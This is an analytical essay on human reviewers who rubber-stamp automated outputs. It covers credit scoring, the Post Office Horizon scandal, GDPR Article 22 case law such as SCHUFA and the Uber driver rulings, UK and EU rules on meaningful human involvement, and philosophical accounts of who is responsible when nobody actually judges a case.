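Nguyen thinks unquestioning trust is useful because it saves effort. He and his wife share a shopping list on their phones, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without asking why. But such trust also lets errors through. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who distinguished loose linkages, where each part of an organisation questions what it receives, from tight linkages, where each part acts on it without question. Tight linkages are efficient, but a failure in one place can spread quickly. A person in a decision pipeline looks like a loose linkage, but if that person acts automatically,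 the linkage is tight, and the organisation may not know it.

### Accepting a conclusion without the evidence

Accepting a conclusion without seeing the evidence is often rational. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) says he believes smoking causes lung cancer but doesn't have the evidence himself. He argues that a person has good reason to believe something if they have good reason to think someone else has good reason to believe it. People who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Even experts depend on each other. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had reached a given number in it.

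An officer who defers to a good score can therefore be rational. But Hardwig also holds that a chain of deference must end with someone who has the evidence. The officer got the applicant's score from the model, which got its data from the credit bureau. Nobody in this chain had evidence of the applicant's true limit, which was in the file.

Hardwig also argues that the case for a claim gets no stronger when another person accepts it on authority. Suppose Anna has evidence for a claim, Carl has evidence against it, and Ben believes the claim because Anna does. Ben's belief gives Carl no further reason to change his mind. Similarly, if three officers follow the score and a fourth finds the true limit on a card statement in the file, the bank shouldn't count this as three against one, because all three officers are relying on the same score.

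If an officer compared the score with several hundred files before deciding to follow it, his deference is evidence that the score is usually right. But anyone who already knows the score's record learns nothing more about this applicant from the officer's click.

### When it is reasonable not to question

Lee and See argue that people should trust a system as much as its abilities warrant, which they call calibration. People who trust a system too much may misuse it, and those who trust it too little may reject help they need. Lee and See also ask how precisely people's trust follows differences in the system's ability, which they call resolution, and whether that trust is specific to particular functions and times.

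Suppose a score gives 10,000 yes/no outputs and 400 are wrong. Half of the errors are among the 500 outputs for customers of the card issuer that doesn't report limits, and the other half are among the remaining 9,500. An officer who expects the score to be right 96 per cent of the time is well calibrated on average, but the score is right only 60 per cent of the time for that issuer's customers and about 98 per cent for everyone else. His trust isn't specific enough, and he could improve his decisions greatly by reading just those 500 files.

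According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a system on its performance, the process by which it works, or the purpose its designers built it for. An officer who knows how the model fills in missing limits has a reason to single out those 500 customers, while one who has only seen the score perform well does not.

A trusting temperament doesn't seem to be the main problem. In an experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say this needs more research.

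Hardwig lists reasons for refusing to defer to an expert, who may, for example, have a stake in the outcome, be lying or be covering for colleagues. These reasons matter more to an outsider than to another expert, who could test the arguments directly.

Together, these accounts suggest that unquestioning reliance is reasonable when someone else has checked, and keeps checking, that the output is reliable for this kind of case, and when the source has no reason to mislead. It is also safer when mistakes are discovered and people can undo them. Relying on a shared shopping list is clearly reasonable, because the couple will notice if they have bought the wrong thing. Following TCAS advisories is also reasonable, although mistakes can be fatal, because pilots have no time to question them and the other crew may be relying on their response.

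The credit score does less well because the bank never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. Accepting the score without question is hardest to justify when the officer's job is to check it, because other people may have stopped checking, assuming that he does.

### What a second signature is worth

Suppose 4 per cent of the bank's outputs are wrong. An officer reviews each output, and a supervisor then reviews the officer's decision. When either of them judges a case, they catch 80 per cent of the errors that reach them, and they never reverse a correct output.

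| What the two people do | Cases still wrong | Errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge, independently | 4% × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16% | 16 |
| The officer judges and the supervisor follows | 4% × 0.2 = 0.8% | 80 |
| Both act automatically | 4% | 400 |

Every row in the file has two signatures. A complaints handler who assumes that both the officer and the supervisor judged each case would expect 16 errors in 10,000 cases, but there might be 400. If the supervisor judges half the cases and follows the officer on the rest, 48 in 10,000 remain wrong.

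The figure of 0.16 per cent is optimistic even for two conscientious people, because they may find the same errors difficult. Suppose both people always catch the obvious half of the errors, but each catches only 60 per cent of the rest. Each still catches 80 per cent overall. The harder errors affect 2 per cent of cases, so 2% × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32 per cent of cases remain wrong, twice as many as before. In the extreme case, four fifths of the errors are visible in the file and nobody can see the rest. The officer then catches every error the supervisor could have caught, so even a careful check by the supervisor adds nothing.

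How much an approval should reassure anyone depends on the ratio

chance of approving a right output ÷ chance of approving a wrong one.

Clerk B approved 99.4 per cent of the right outputs and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.5. Before she reviews an output, the odds that it is right are 24 to 1. Her approval raises them to about 60 to 1. The officer who approves everything has a ratio of 1, so that officer's approval leaves the odds at 24 to 1. An approval is evidence that an output is right only if the person would have been less likely to approve it had it been wrong.

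An empty review can be worse than none if it makes other people less careful. The EDPS warns that both the organisations using a system and the people it affects may wrongly assume that human operators will catch any anomalies. A bank that knows nobody reads the files might audit a sample of refusals, but one that believes its officers read them may not. An officer may also assume that the supervisor will catch any mistakes, while the supervisor assumes that the officer has read the file. In the flight simulator experiments, a second crew member made no significant difference.

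### Approvals that come back as evidence

An organisation may also use recorded approvals to judge the system. Suppose the bank measures accuracy by how often its officers' final decisions match the system's outputs. With the officer who approves every output, the system appears to be 100 per cent accurate when it is actually 96 per cent accurate. With clerk B, who overrides 3 per cent of outputs, it appears to be 97 per cent accurate, so the bank could conclude that the system works best in the branch where nobody checks it.

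The approvals can also affect the next system. If the bank trains a new model on its officers' final decisions, each wrong output that an officer approved becomes an example of a right answer. The new model can then learn to refuse customers of the card issuer that doesn't report limits. Officers approve those refusals, and the bank uses them to train the model after that. Each new model may seem to confirm the last one, although nobody has looked at a card statement.

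Training a model on repayment records would correct only the wrong approvals, because refused applicants have no repayment record. To find the wrong refusals, the bank has to review a sample of refused files independently or lend to some of the people it would normally refuse.

This reasoning shows how the loop could work but doesn't establish how common it is. An organisation could measure the loop by comparing its recorded approvals with an independent review of the same cases, but those with the worst loops are probably the least likely to do so.

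### The Post Office and Horizon

In Britain, people acted on the outputs of an accounting system called Horizon as if they were facts, with terrible results. The Post Office began introducing Horizon in 1999 in branches run by sub-postmasters. The system calculated how much money a branch should have and showed a shortfall if the branch had less.

A shortfall can mean that money is missing or that the calculation is wrong. If Horizon shows that a branch should have £30,000 and the sub-postmaster counts £26,000, the £4,000 difference doesn't show which figure to believe. The Post Office demanded money from sub-postmasters and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

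Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains that sub-postmasters who blamed the computer could not establish this in any audit, investigation or court proceedings. In principle, each of these was a separate chance to catch an error, but if an auditor, an investigator and a court all start from the same Horizon figure, their agreement is not further evidence that the figure is correct. Not all of this was automatic, since the article also says that the Post Office failed to disclose information that would have alerted sub-postmasters to the faults.

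English law made the figures harder to challenge. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors relying on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended relying instead on a presumption that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there was evidence to the contrary. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) notes that this included computers. Parliament repealed section 69 in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the current position to that Act. The Post Office, which had argued for the change according to Solicitors Journal, could then prosecute without proving that Horizon was reliable.

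Without a presumption of this kind, prosecutors might have to prove that every till and telephone log worked, even when nobody doubted it. But a defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence of a fault, and sub-postmasters could see their own screens but not the software behind them. The Post Office was in a better position to find out about faults, but it was also the alleged victim and often the prosecutor. Hardwig counts that sort of stake in the outcome as a reason not to defer.

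The presumption also misleads because courts don't see a random sample of a computer's outputs. Suppose that in one year Horizon wrongly shows a large shortfall at 10 of 10,000 branches, and that 10 sub-postmasters at other branches steal large sums. Horizon's figures are correct for 99.9 per cent of branches, and someone could fairly call it reliable. But the Post Office investigates only the 20 branches with large shortfalls, and Horizon's figures are wrong for half of those.

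In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to overturn the convictions, which numbered around 900 according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends 'inappropriate and harmful' position on Capture appeals*. By May 2026 three convictions based on older Post Office software had also reached the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was contesting all three appeals. That software dates from when section 69 still required prosecutors to show that a computer had worked. If the appeals succeed, they will suggest that this requirement was not enough protection by itself.

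In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption and accepted responses until 15 April 2025. A call for evidence doesn't change the law, so the presumption remains in force until Parliament or the courts replace it.

Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the call, argued that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date, because the justice system now uses AI systems whose outputs are only probabilities. Such a system can work correctly and still produce a wrong result, and so can simpler software. The computer that scored the loan applicant at 612 calculated her score exactly as its designers intended, but from a record with no credit limit in it. A court that presumed the computer was working correctly would have been right, even though the score was wrong.

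## When the law treats a human step as automated

In the European Union, a bank that lets software refuse a loan has duties to the applicant that it wouldn't have if an officer had decided. Legislators, regulators and judges have tried several ways to stop organisations from escaping such duties through quasi-automation, and they don't all consider the same factors.

### Article 22 and token involvement

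Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and protects the person, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. The organisation must also give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

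Human involvement before a decision may take the decision outside Article 22 altogether, while human intervention afterwards is one of the safeguards that Article 22 provides. If any click counted as involvement, a bank officer who simply clicked to accept the software's refusal would leave an applicant worse off than if the software had refused her on its own. She could no longer demand that a human look at her case, because officially a human would already have done so.

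The Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, rejected this reading in *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). It warned that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", a position that the campaign group Privacy International (2017) supported in its comments on the draft. In an example close to that of the loan officer, the Working Party said that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Human oversight has to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", in the words of the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. The reviewer also needs the authority and competence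 to change the decision.

"Actual influence" could mean being able to change a result or having changed one. The officer could approve a loan, but he never has. The word "routinely" suggests that the Working Party cared about what reviewers do as well as what they may do. It also wanted them to consider all the relevant data, which the officer can't do without opening the file. But the guidelines don't bind the courts.

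The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has taken a similar position. A draft it published in March 2025 would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The AP has also found that nearly two in five Dutch residents don't know they have a right to human intervention, so many people who could use this right probably never do.

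### SCHUFA: a score that is itself a decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores that lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the company involved. The court ruled without examining what the bank's staff had done.

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit scores. It assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

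OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision, given that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges took the wording of Article 22 as three conditions, all of which had to hold:

(a) There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The judges concluded that the word was broad enough to cover calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability.

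(b) The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.

(c) The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the applicant's score is too low. The Court of Justice concluded from this that the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

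The judges concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit, the company that produces the score is making an automated decision. They applied the word "solely" to SCHUFA's calculation, which involved no human and would not change if the bank hired more officers. They therefore didn't have to decide whether a bank employee's approval was genuine.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its logic under the rules for automated decisions. The bank might have that duty but usually couldn't fulfil it, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA arrives at a score. In the case of the woman with the misreported card limit, her bank can tell her that she scored 612, but only the company that calculated the score can tell her that its model used her highest past balance in place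 of the missing limit.

The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so SCHUFA must qualify for one of the three exceptions to produce such scores at all. A German statute on scoring was one possible basis for an exception, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, partly because it regulates how firms use scores and not how agencies produce them.

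Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to similar practices. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled certain automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and that two months later a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on people before visiting their homes.

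### Does this stretch the word "decision"?

In ordinary language a score is a prediction, and SCHUFA had a point when it said that it refused nobody. The legal scholar Nathan Genicot welcomes the judgment in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), but he sees a difficulty, because whether a score is a decision now seems to depend on what its buyer does with it.

Imagine that an agency sells the same score of 612 to two banks. The first refuses everyone under 640, while officers at the second read the files and lend to a third of applicants below that score. The agency has made a decision about the first bank's applicant but perhaps not about the second's, although it produced both scores in the same way. The agency also has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know who will use the score or how. Landlords, employers and insurers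 may all want credit scores, and each may weigh them differently.

Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, regardless of what happens to it later. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them. This approach would be easier to apply, but it would stretch the meaning of "decision" further by including even a score that an officer looked at and set aside.

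The judgment also complicates remedies. Human intervention under Article 22 must come from the organisation responsible for the automated decision. If that is the credit agency, its employee can correct the missing card limit but can't grant the loan. A bank officer can grant the loan but can't correct the agency's records. The judges didn't rule out that the bank's refusal might also be an automated decision, in which case the applicant could turn to both organisations. But she would then need someone to establish whether the bank officer's involvement was genuine, a question the judges avoided in SCHUFA.

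The broad reading of "decision" still had a practical justification. Under the narrow reading, an agency whose score settled nearly every application could have escaped Article 22 because its customers had employees click to confirm the result. The court accepted a strained meaning of the word to keep the protection from being empty, and that meaning is least strained when the customer follows the score every time.

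### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already addressed the human step directly in three linked judgments on 4 April 2023. Drivers had brought claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, seeking information about how the companies had used algorithms to manage them, including why some had lost their accounts.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary by a foundation that collects information on pay and labour law, reports that the drivers received a notice, had no personal contact and lost a significant part of their income. Uber argued that these decisions weren't automated because humans had reviewed what the algorithms flagged. A lower court accepted this, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court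 Chambers. A barrister from those chambers assisted the drivers' lawyer, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, an EU agency's record, describes the finding in much the same way.

The Amsterdam court therefore examined the role of the people in the process, whereas the Court of Justice looked past them eight months later. The Amsterdam court held that, on these facts, the human reviews did not take the deactivations outside Article 22, but it left open whether human review could do so in other cases. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that Uber had wrongly rejected requests for information from three of the four plaintiffs in the deactivation case, but that the fourth had not sufficiently shown this.

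The other two judgments covered decisions that software makes all day. According to WageIndicator, one concerned Uber's prices, average ratings and "batched matching", its system for pairing drivers with passengers. In the other, Ola's drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated journeys. The court classed several of these processes as automated decisions too, including the calculation of fraud scores.

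The drivers won a right to information, which Uber was slow to honour. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that in October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations, following complaints by 171 French drivers. The fine covered the years 2018 to 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The AP also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about this. Uber has since stopped the practices, but it has appealed against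 the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

Uber's decisions were automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that worked with the AP on the case. In the terms used here, they were automated system actions, and the AP did not find that Uber's staff had rubber-stamped them. The fine is strong evidence of how seriously regulators take Article 22, but it doesn't show how much human review would have been enough. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said only that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

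That question may come up in the appeal. TechRadar's *'A computer should not make decisions on its own'* (2026) reports that Uber said fraud suspensions were generally short and that it did not permanently deactivate drivers without human review. The claim about human review conflicts with the AP's finding about drivers with persistently low ratings. If the judges find that somebody did review those cases, they will have to ask whether the review was meaningful, as the Amsterdam court did in 2023.

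The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would rewrite Article 22, replacing the individual right with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, it would also make clear that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. It was still a proposal in August 2026. If legislators adopt it, a bank could find it easier to justify openly automated refusals, and would then have less reason to pay someone to click to approve them. But the applicant would find it harder to object that an officer could have read her file.

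### "No meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but later changed this part of it. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK version has defined a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who applies this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Working Party's idea about token gestures was advisory guidance and is now part of the statute, although the statute doesn't define "meaningful".

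The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, offers an explanation in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. In the ICO's view, the human should

(a) assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome,

(b) be able to influence the outcome,

(c) have the discretion and authority to change the decision,

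(d) have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, and

(e) take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The officer who never opens a file may satisfy (b), (c) and (d), but he fails (a) and (e) because he assesses nothing and considers only the score. The applicant's rights are the same whether he does this out of habit, from fear of his manager or because 60 people are waiting.

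Having good reasons for a policy of following the score doesn't seem to help the bank either. The ICO wants the human to apply the criteria every time they decide about a person, and says ad hoc spot checks aren't enough because some decisions would go unchecked. An officer who compared several hundred scores with the files, and then decided to always follow the score, has not reviewed the next applicant's case. He may be acting sensibly, as in the example where reading a file cost more than it saved, but the refusal would still count as automated.

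The human also has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system doesn't count, because it happens long before the decision, and neither does typing in the data. The managers who chose the cut-off of 640 are therefore not meaningfully involved in any one refusal.

The ICO says that not every automatic result is a decision. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, the software that rejects the others only applies a rule that a human has set. A credit score, unlike a type of card, is an evaluation of the customer, so "refuse everyone under 640" is a different sort of rule, though the bank might argue otherwise. The bank is much closer to the ICO's example of a lettings platform, which uses people's payment history and other behaviour to work out whether they may rent expensive properties.

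By contrast, the ICO describes an employer whose clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness. An HR manager reviews the data and then issues a warning. The ICO treats the manager's review as meaningful involvement even though she acted on the flag, and it doesn't consider how often she decides not to act on one.

The classification matters less in the UK than in the EU. UK organisations may generally make automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards, such as telling people about the decision and letting them contest it or ask for human intervention. Tighter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data. A UK bank whose officers only click to confirm a system's output may therefore be able to keep its process, but it has to treat the refusals as automated and give applicants these safeguards. According to the ICO, it should also keep a record of how a human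 was involved.

### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems that people oversee, but it doesn't settle whether a particular decision was automated. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

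These requirements mostly concern what overseers are able to do. The credit officer might have a well-designed screen that shows the card statement beside the score and warns him about automation bias, and still click "refuse" every time. Skitka's follow-up experiment with students suggests that awareness of the bias may not change much. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers more of the officer's situation but does not directly address whether he opens the file.

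Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

A system's influence on decisions does affect whether the Act classifies it as high-risk. A system on the Act's list of sensitive uses can be exempt from that classification if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a developer of credit scores couldn't avoid Article 14 by saying that an officer makes the final decision.

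These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

### Officials who surrender their discretion

An older rule, unrelated to computers, requires public officials to exercise the discretion that a statute gives them. In English law, and in legal systems descended from it, a court can quash a decision if the official handed it to someone else without authority or followed a policy so rigidly that no argument could have changed the outcome.

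In a 1970 planning case, the High Court quashed a decision made under a standing policy of deference. A company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland, and the housing minister refused permission on appeal because his policy was not to release such land if the agriculture minister objected. The court held that he could give the agriculture minister's opinion great weight, but that he had in effect let his colleague decide. A court could make the same objection to a policy of refusing whenever a score fell below a cut-off.

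Policies are lawful as long as they leave room for exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, decided the same year, a government department gave grants for equipment but refused them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. It lost because the department had considered its arguments. Lord Reid said that an authority with many applications could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided it was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

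That standard is lower than the ICO's. A benefits officer could meet it while following the score in nearly every case without looking further, as long as she paid attention when a claimant wrote in to say that the data were wrong. This is realistic for an office with thousands of claims, but it protects only people who know what to object to. It would not help the woman with the misreported card limit, because she doesn't know about the error.

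Treating an automatic act as no decision can also harm the person it affects. In 2014 an Australian tax official entered a taxpayer's details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to let him off some of the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, but the tax office later demanded the interest, saying that the letter was a mistake and that nobody had decided to waive it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges of Australia's Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision required a mental process of reaching a conclusion, which the official hadn't gone through. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, warned that the legal concept of a decision has to adapt to automated systems. The taxpayer lost a concession he had relied on because nobody was found to have made a decision, whereas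 under the GDPR a finding that nobody really judged a case gives the applicant more rights.

### Doctors who deny claims

Some American states now tell health insurers what a human reviewer must do. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That reviewer must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

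ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed a rejection every 1.2 seconds on average. That would satisfy a rule that required only a doctor's signature, but not California's rule, since nobody can consider a medical history in that time. An Arizona law that took effect in the summer of 2026 is even more direct, requiring the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

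These laws let insurers use software to approve claims. They protect patients against wrong denials, and a patient whose claim is approved usually has no reason to want a doctor's judgement. The GDPR's word "solely" applies to favourable and unfavourable decisions alike, although few people complain about an automated decision in their favour.

### Powers, conduct and influence

The tests' results agree more than one might expect for the officer who never opens a file, but they differ for a colleague who reads every file and, because the score is a good guide, ends up refusing 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 640. In the table, the rule on discretion applies as if the two officers worked for a public body, and the Californian rule as if they were doctors reviewing claims.

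| Test | What it mainly looks at | Officer who never opens the file | Officer who reads and refuses 97 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA judgment | Influence of the score | Producing the score is an automated decision | Probably the same |
| Working Party guidelines | Powers and conduct | Automated | Not automated |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Conduct | Probably automated | Probably not automated |
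| ICO draft guidance | Powers, training and conduct in each case | Automated | Not automated |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design of the system and powers of the overseer | May comply | May comply |
| Rule against surrendering discretion | Openness to new arguments | Unlawful if he would ignore them | Lawful |
| California's claims law | Qualifications and conduct | Unlawful | Lawful |

The easiest test to apply is whether a person has the power to change the decision, but an officer who just clicks to accept each output can pass it without changing anything for the applicant. How the officer actually handles cases is closer to what matters to the applicant, but it is harder to prove. The GDPR helps by requiring organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so a bank that claims its officers judge each case should be able to produce some evidence of it.

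A score's influence can be measured from a table of scores and outcomes, without knowing anything about the officers. That suits the purpose of the SCHUFA judgment, which was to hold the maker of a powerful score responsible for it. But measuring influence would be a poor way to judge the officers because, like the override rate, it can't distinguish officers who never check the score from those who check it and find it right.

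## Who is accountable for an act that nobody judged

The woman with the misreported card limit learns that the bank refused her because of that error, and that the officer who clicked "refuse" never opened her file. She may want an explanation, someone to blame, and compensation. The officer, his manager and the bank might each owe her only one of these.

### Answering, taking the blame and paying

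People answer for an act by explaining it to someone entitled to an explanation. They are to blame for an act if they deserve resentment or punishment for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) counts both as forms of responsibility. Paying for the harm is separate, since an employer usually has to pay for harm an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

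The officer can answer for very little, because he can tell the applicant her score but not how the missing limit lowered it. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) asks whether the presence of a human in an automated process implies accountability or is largely symbolic. Here, the officer's presence gives the applicant someone to complain to but no explanation of what went wrong.

Blame is harder to settle. According to Matthias, a person is responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. The officer could have approved the loan, but he didn't know about the card limit. He would have known if he had opened the file, so whether he is to blame depends on whose fault it is that he didn't open it.

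### The officer, his past choices or his managers

On the simplest view, the officer is responsible because he refused the applicant. The bank gave him the power to approve, he took on the job of checking, and the click was his own act even if he made it out of habit. This view also gives officers a reason to pay attention, because they can't escape responsibility by not thinking. But it makes him equally responsible whether he had ten minutes for the file or two, and whether or not his manager would have punished him for approving.

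Many philosophers trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is to blame for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, the officer may be to blame for today's refusal because he decided last spring to stop reading files.

Manuel Vargas objects in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often can't foresee where an earlier choice will lead. He imagines a teenager who makes himself obnoxious to become popular. Years later, as a manager, that same person is cruel to the staff he lays off. The teenager couldn't have foreseen the layoffs. An officer who drifts into the habit of following a score may never have made a choice that the habit can be traced to. If he adopted it as a policy, it is easier to trace, but he may have had good reasons for adopting it before a card issuer stopped reporting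 limits. In that case his fault, if any, is that he never checked the policy again.

Another view is that the people who designed or ordered the process are responsible. They decided that an officer would handle 200 refusals a day, see only a score and two buttons, and risk a bad review for approving a low score. They could foresee how officers would respond, and had the power to change the process. Wilson and colleagues cite the researcher Ben Green, who argues that requiring human oversight lets government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Courts sometimes hold people other than the operator responsible. After the Überlingen collision, in which a controller had been working alone at night, a Swiss court convicted four of his employer's staff, including managers, of negligent homicide.

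However, many people usually help design a process. The modeller who decided how to handle missing limits may have assumed that officers would read the files. The manager who set the workload may not have known that limits could be missing. Each may have acted reasonably given what they knew, yet together their decisions deprived the applicant of her loan.

### A responsibility gap

Matthias argues that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. Traditionally, the user is responsible if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it is defective. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This works because the user knows what the machine will do and can decide how to use it.

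Machines that learn while they operate don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building ordered the delay, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame anyone. He thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it has to deal with this gap in responsibility. When an accident is nobody's fault, society already spreads the cost through taxes and insurance.

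This argument doesn't show a gap in the loan case. The cut-off of 640 doesn't learn, and the bank could have found out how the model treats missing limits. The officer also had control over the refusal, but didn't use it.

Matthias considers having a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer, because the system is meant for places that have no expert. The bank does have someone to check each output, but that person takes responsibility without checking. If this leaves nobody to blame, the cause is how the bank organises its work, which it can change.

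Somebody can be accountable for the decision to use a machine even if the machine learns. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without warning buyers of the dangers.

### Habit, policy, compulsion and overload

These views give different answers depending on why the officer didn't judge the case.

| Why the officer didn't judge | The person who acted is responsible | Responsibility traces back to an earlier choice | Those who set up the process are responsible | Is there a gap? |
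|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Officer | Perhaps nobody, if he never chose to stop reading | Managers, if they should have expected it | Possibly |
| Policy | Officer | Officer, if he adopted it carelessly or should have rechecked it | Managers, if they encouraged it | Only if the policy was reasonable and nobody could have known it had stopped working |
| Compulsion | Officer | The manager who penalised approvals | The same manager | No |
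| Overload | Officer | Whoever set the workload | The same people | No |

The first view gives the same answer in every case, which is a reason to doubt it as an account of blame. An officer whose manager would dismiss him for approving a loan is less to blame than a colleague who doesn't bother to open the file.

But compulsion and overload don't excuse everything. The frightened officer could perhaps report his manager, depending on what would happen to him if he did. The overloaded officer has time to read 48 of his 200 files, so he can be held accountable for which 48 he chooses. He can also tell the bank that he hasn't read the rest. If he marks all 200 as reviewed, he is to blame for the false record, though not for the workload.

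Blame is hardest to assign when the act came from habit. It seems harsh to blame the officer for a change he didn't notice. But the bank had good reason to expect it, since psychologists have known for decades that consistent practice makes responses automatic. If the bank has someone make the same click thousands of times and never checks whether he still reads the files, it deserves most of the blame.

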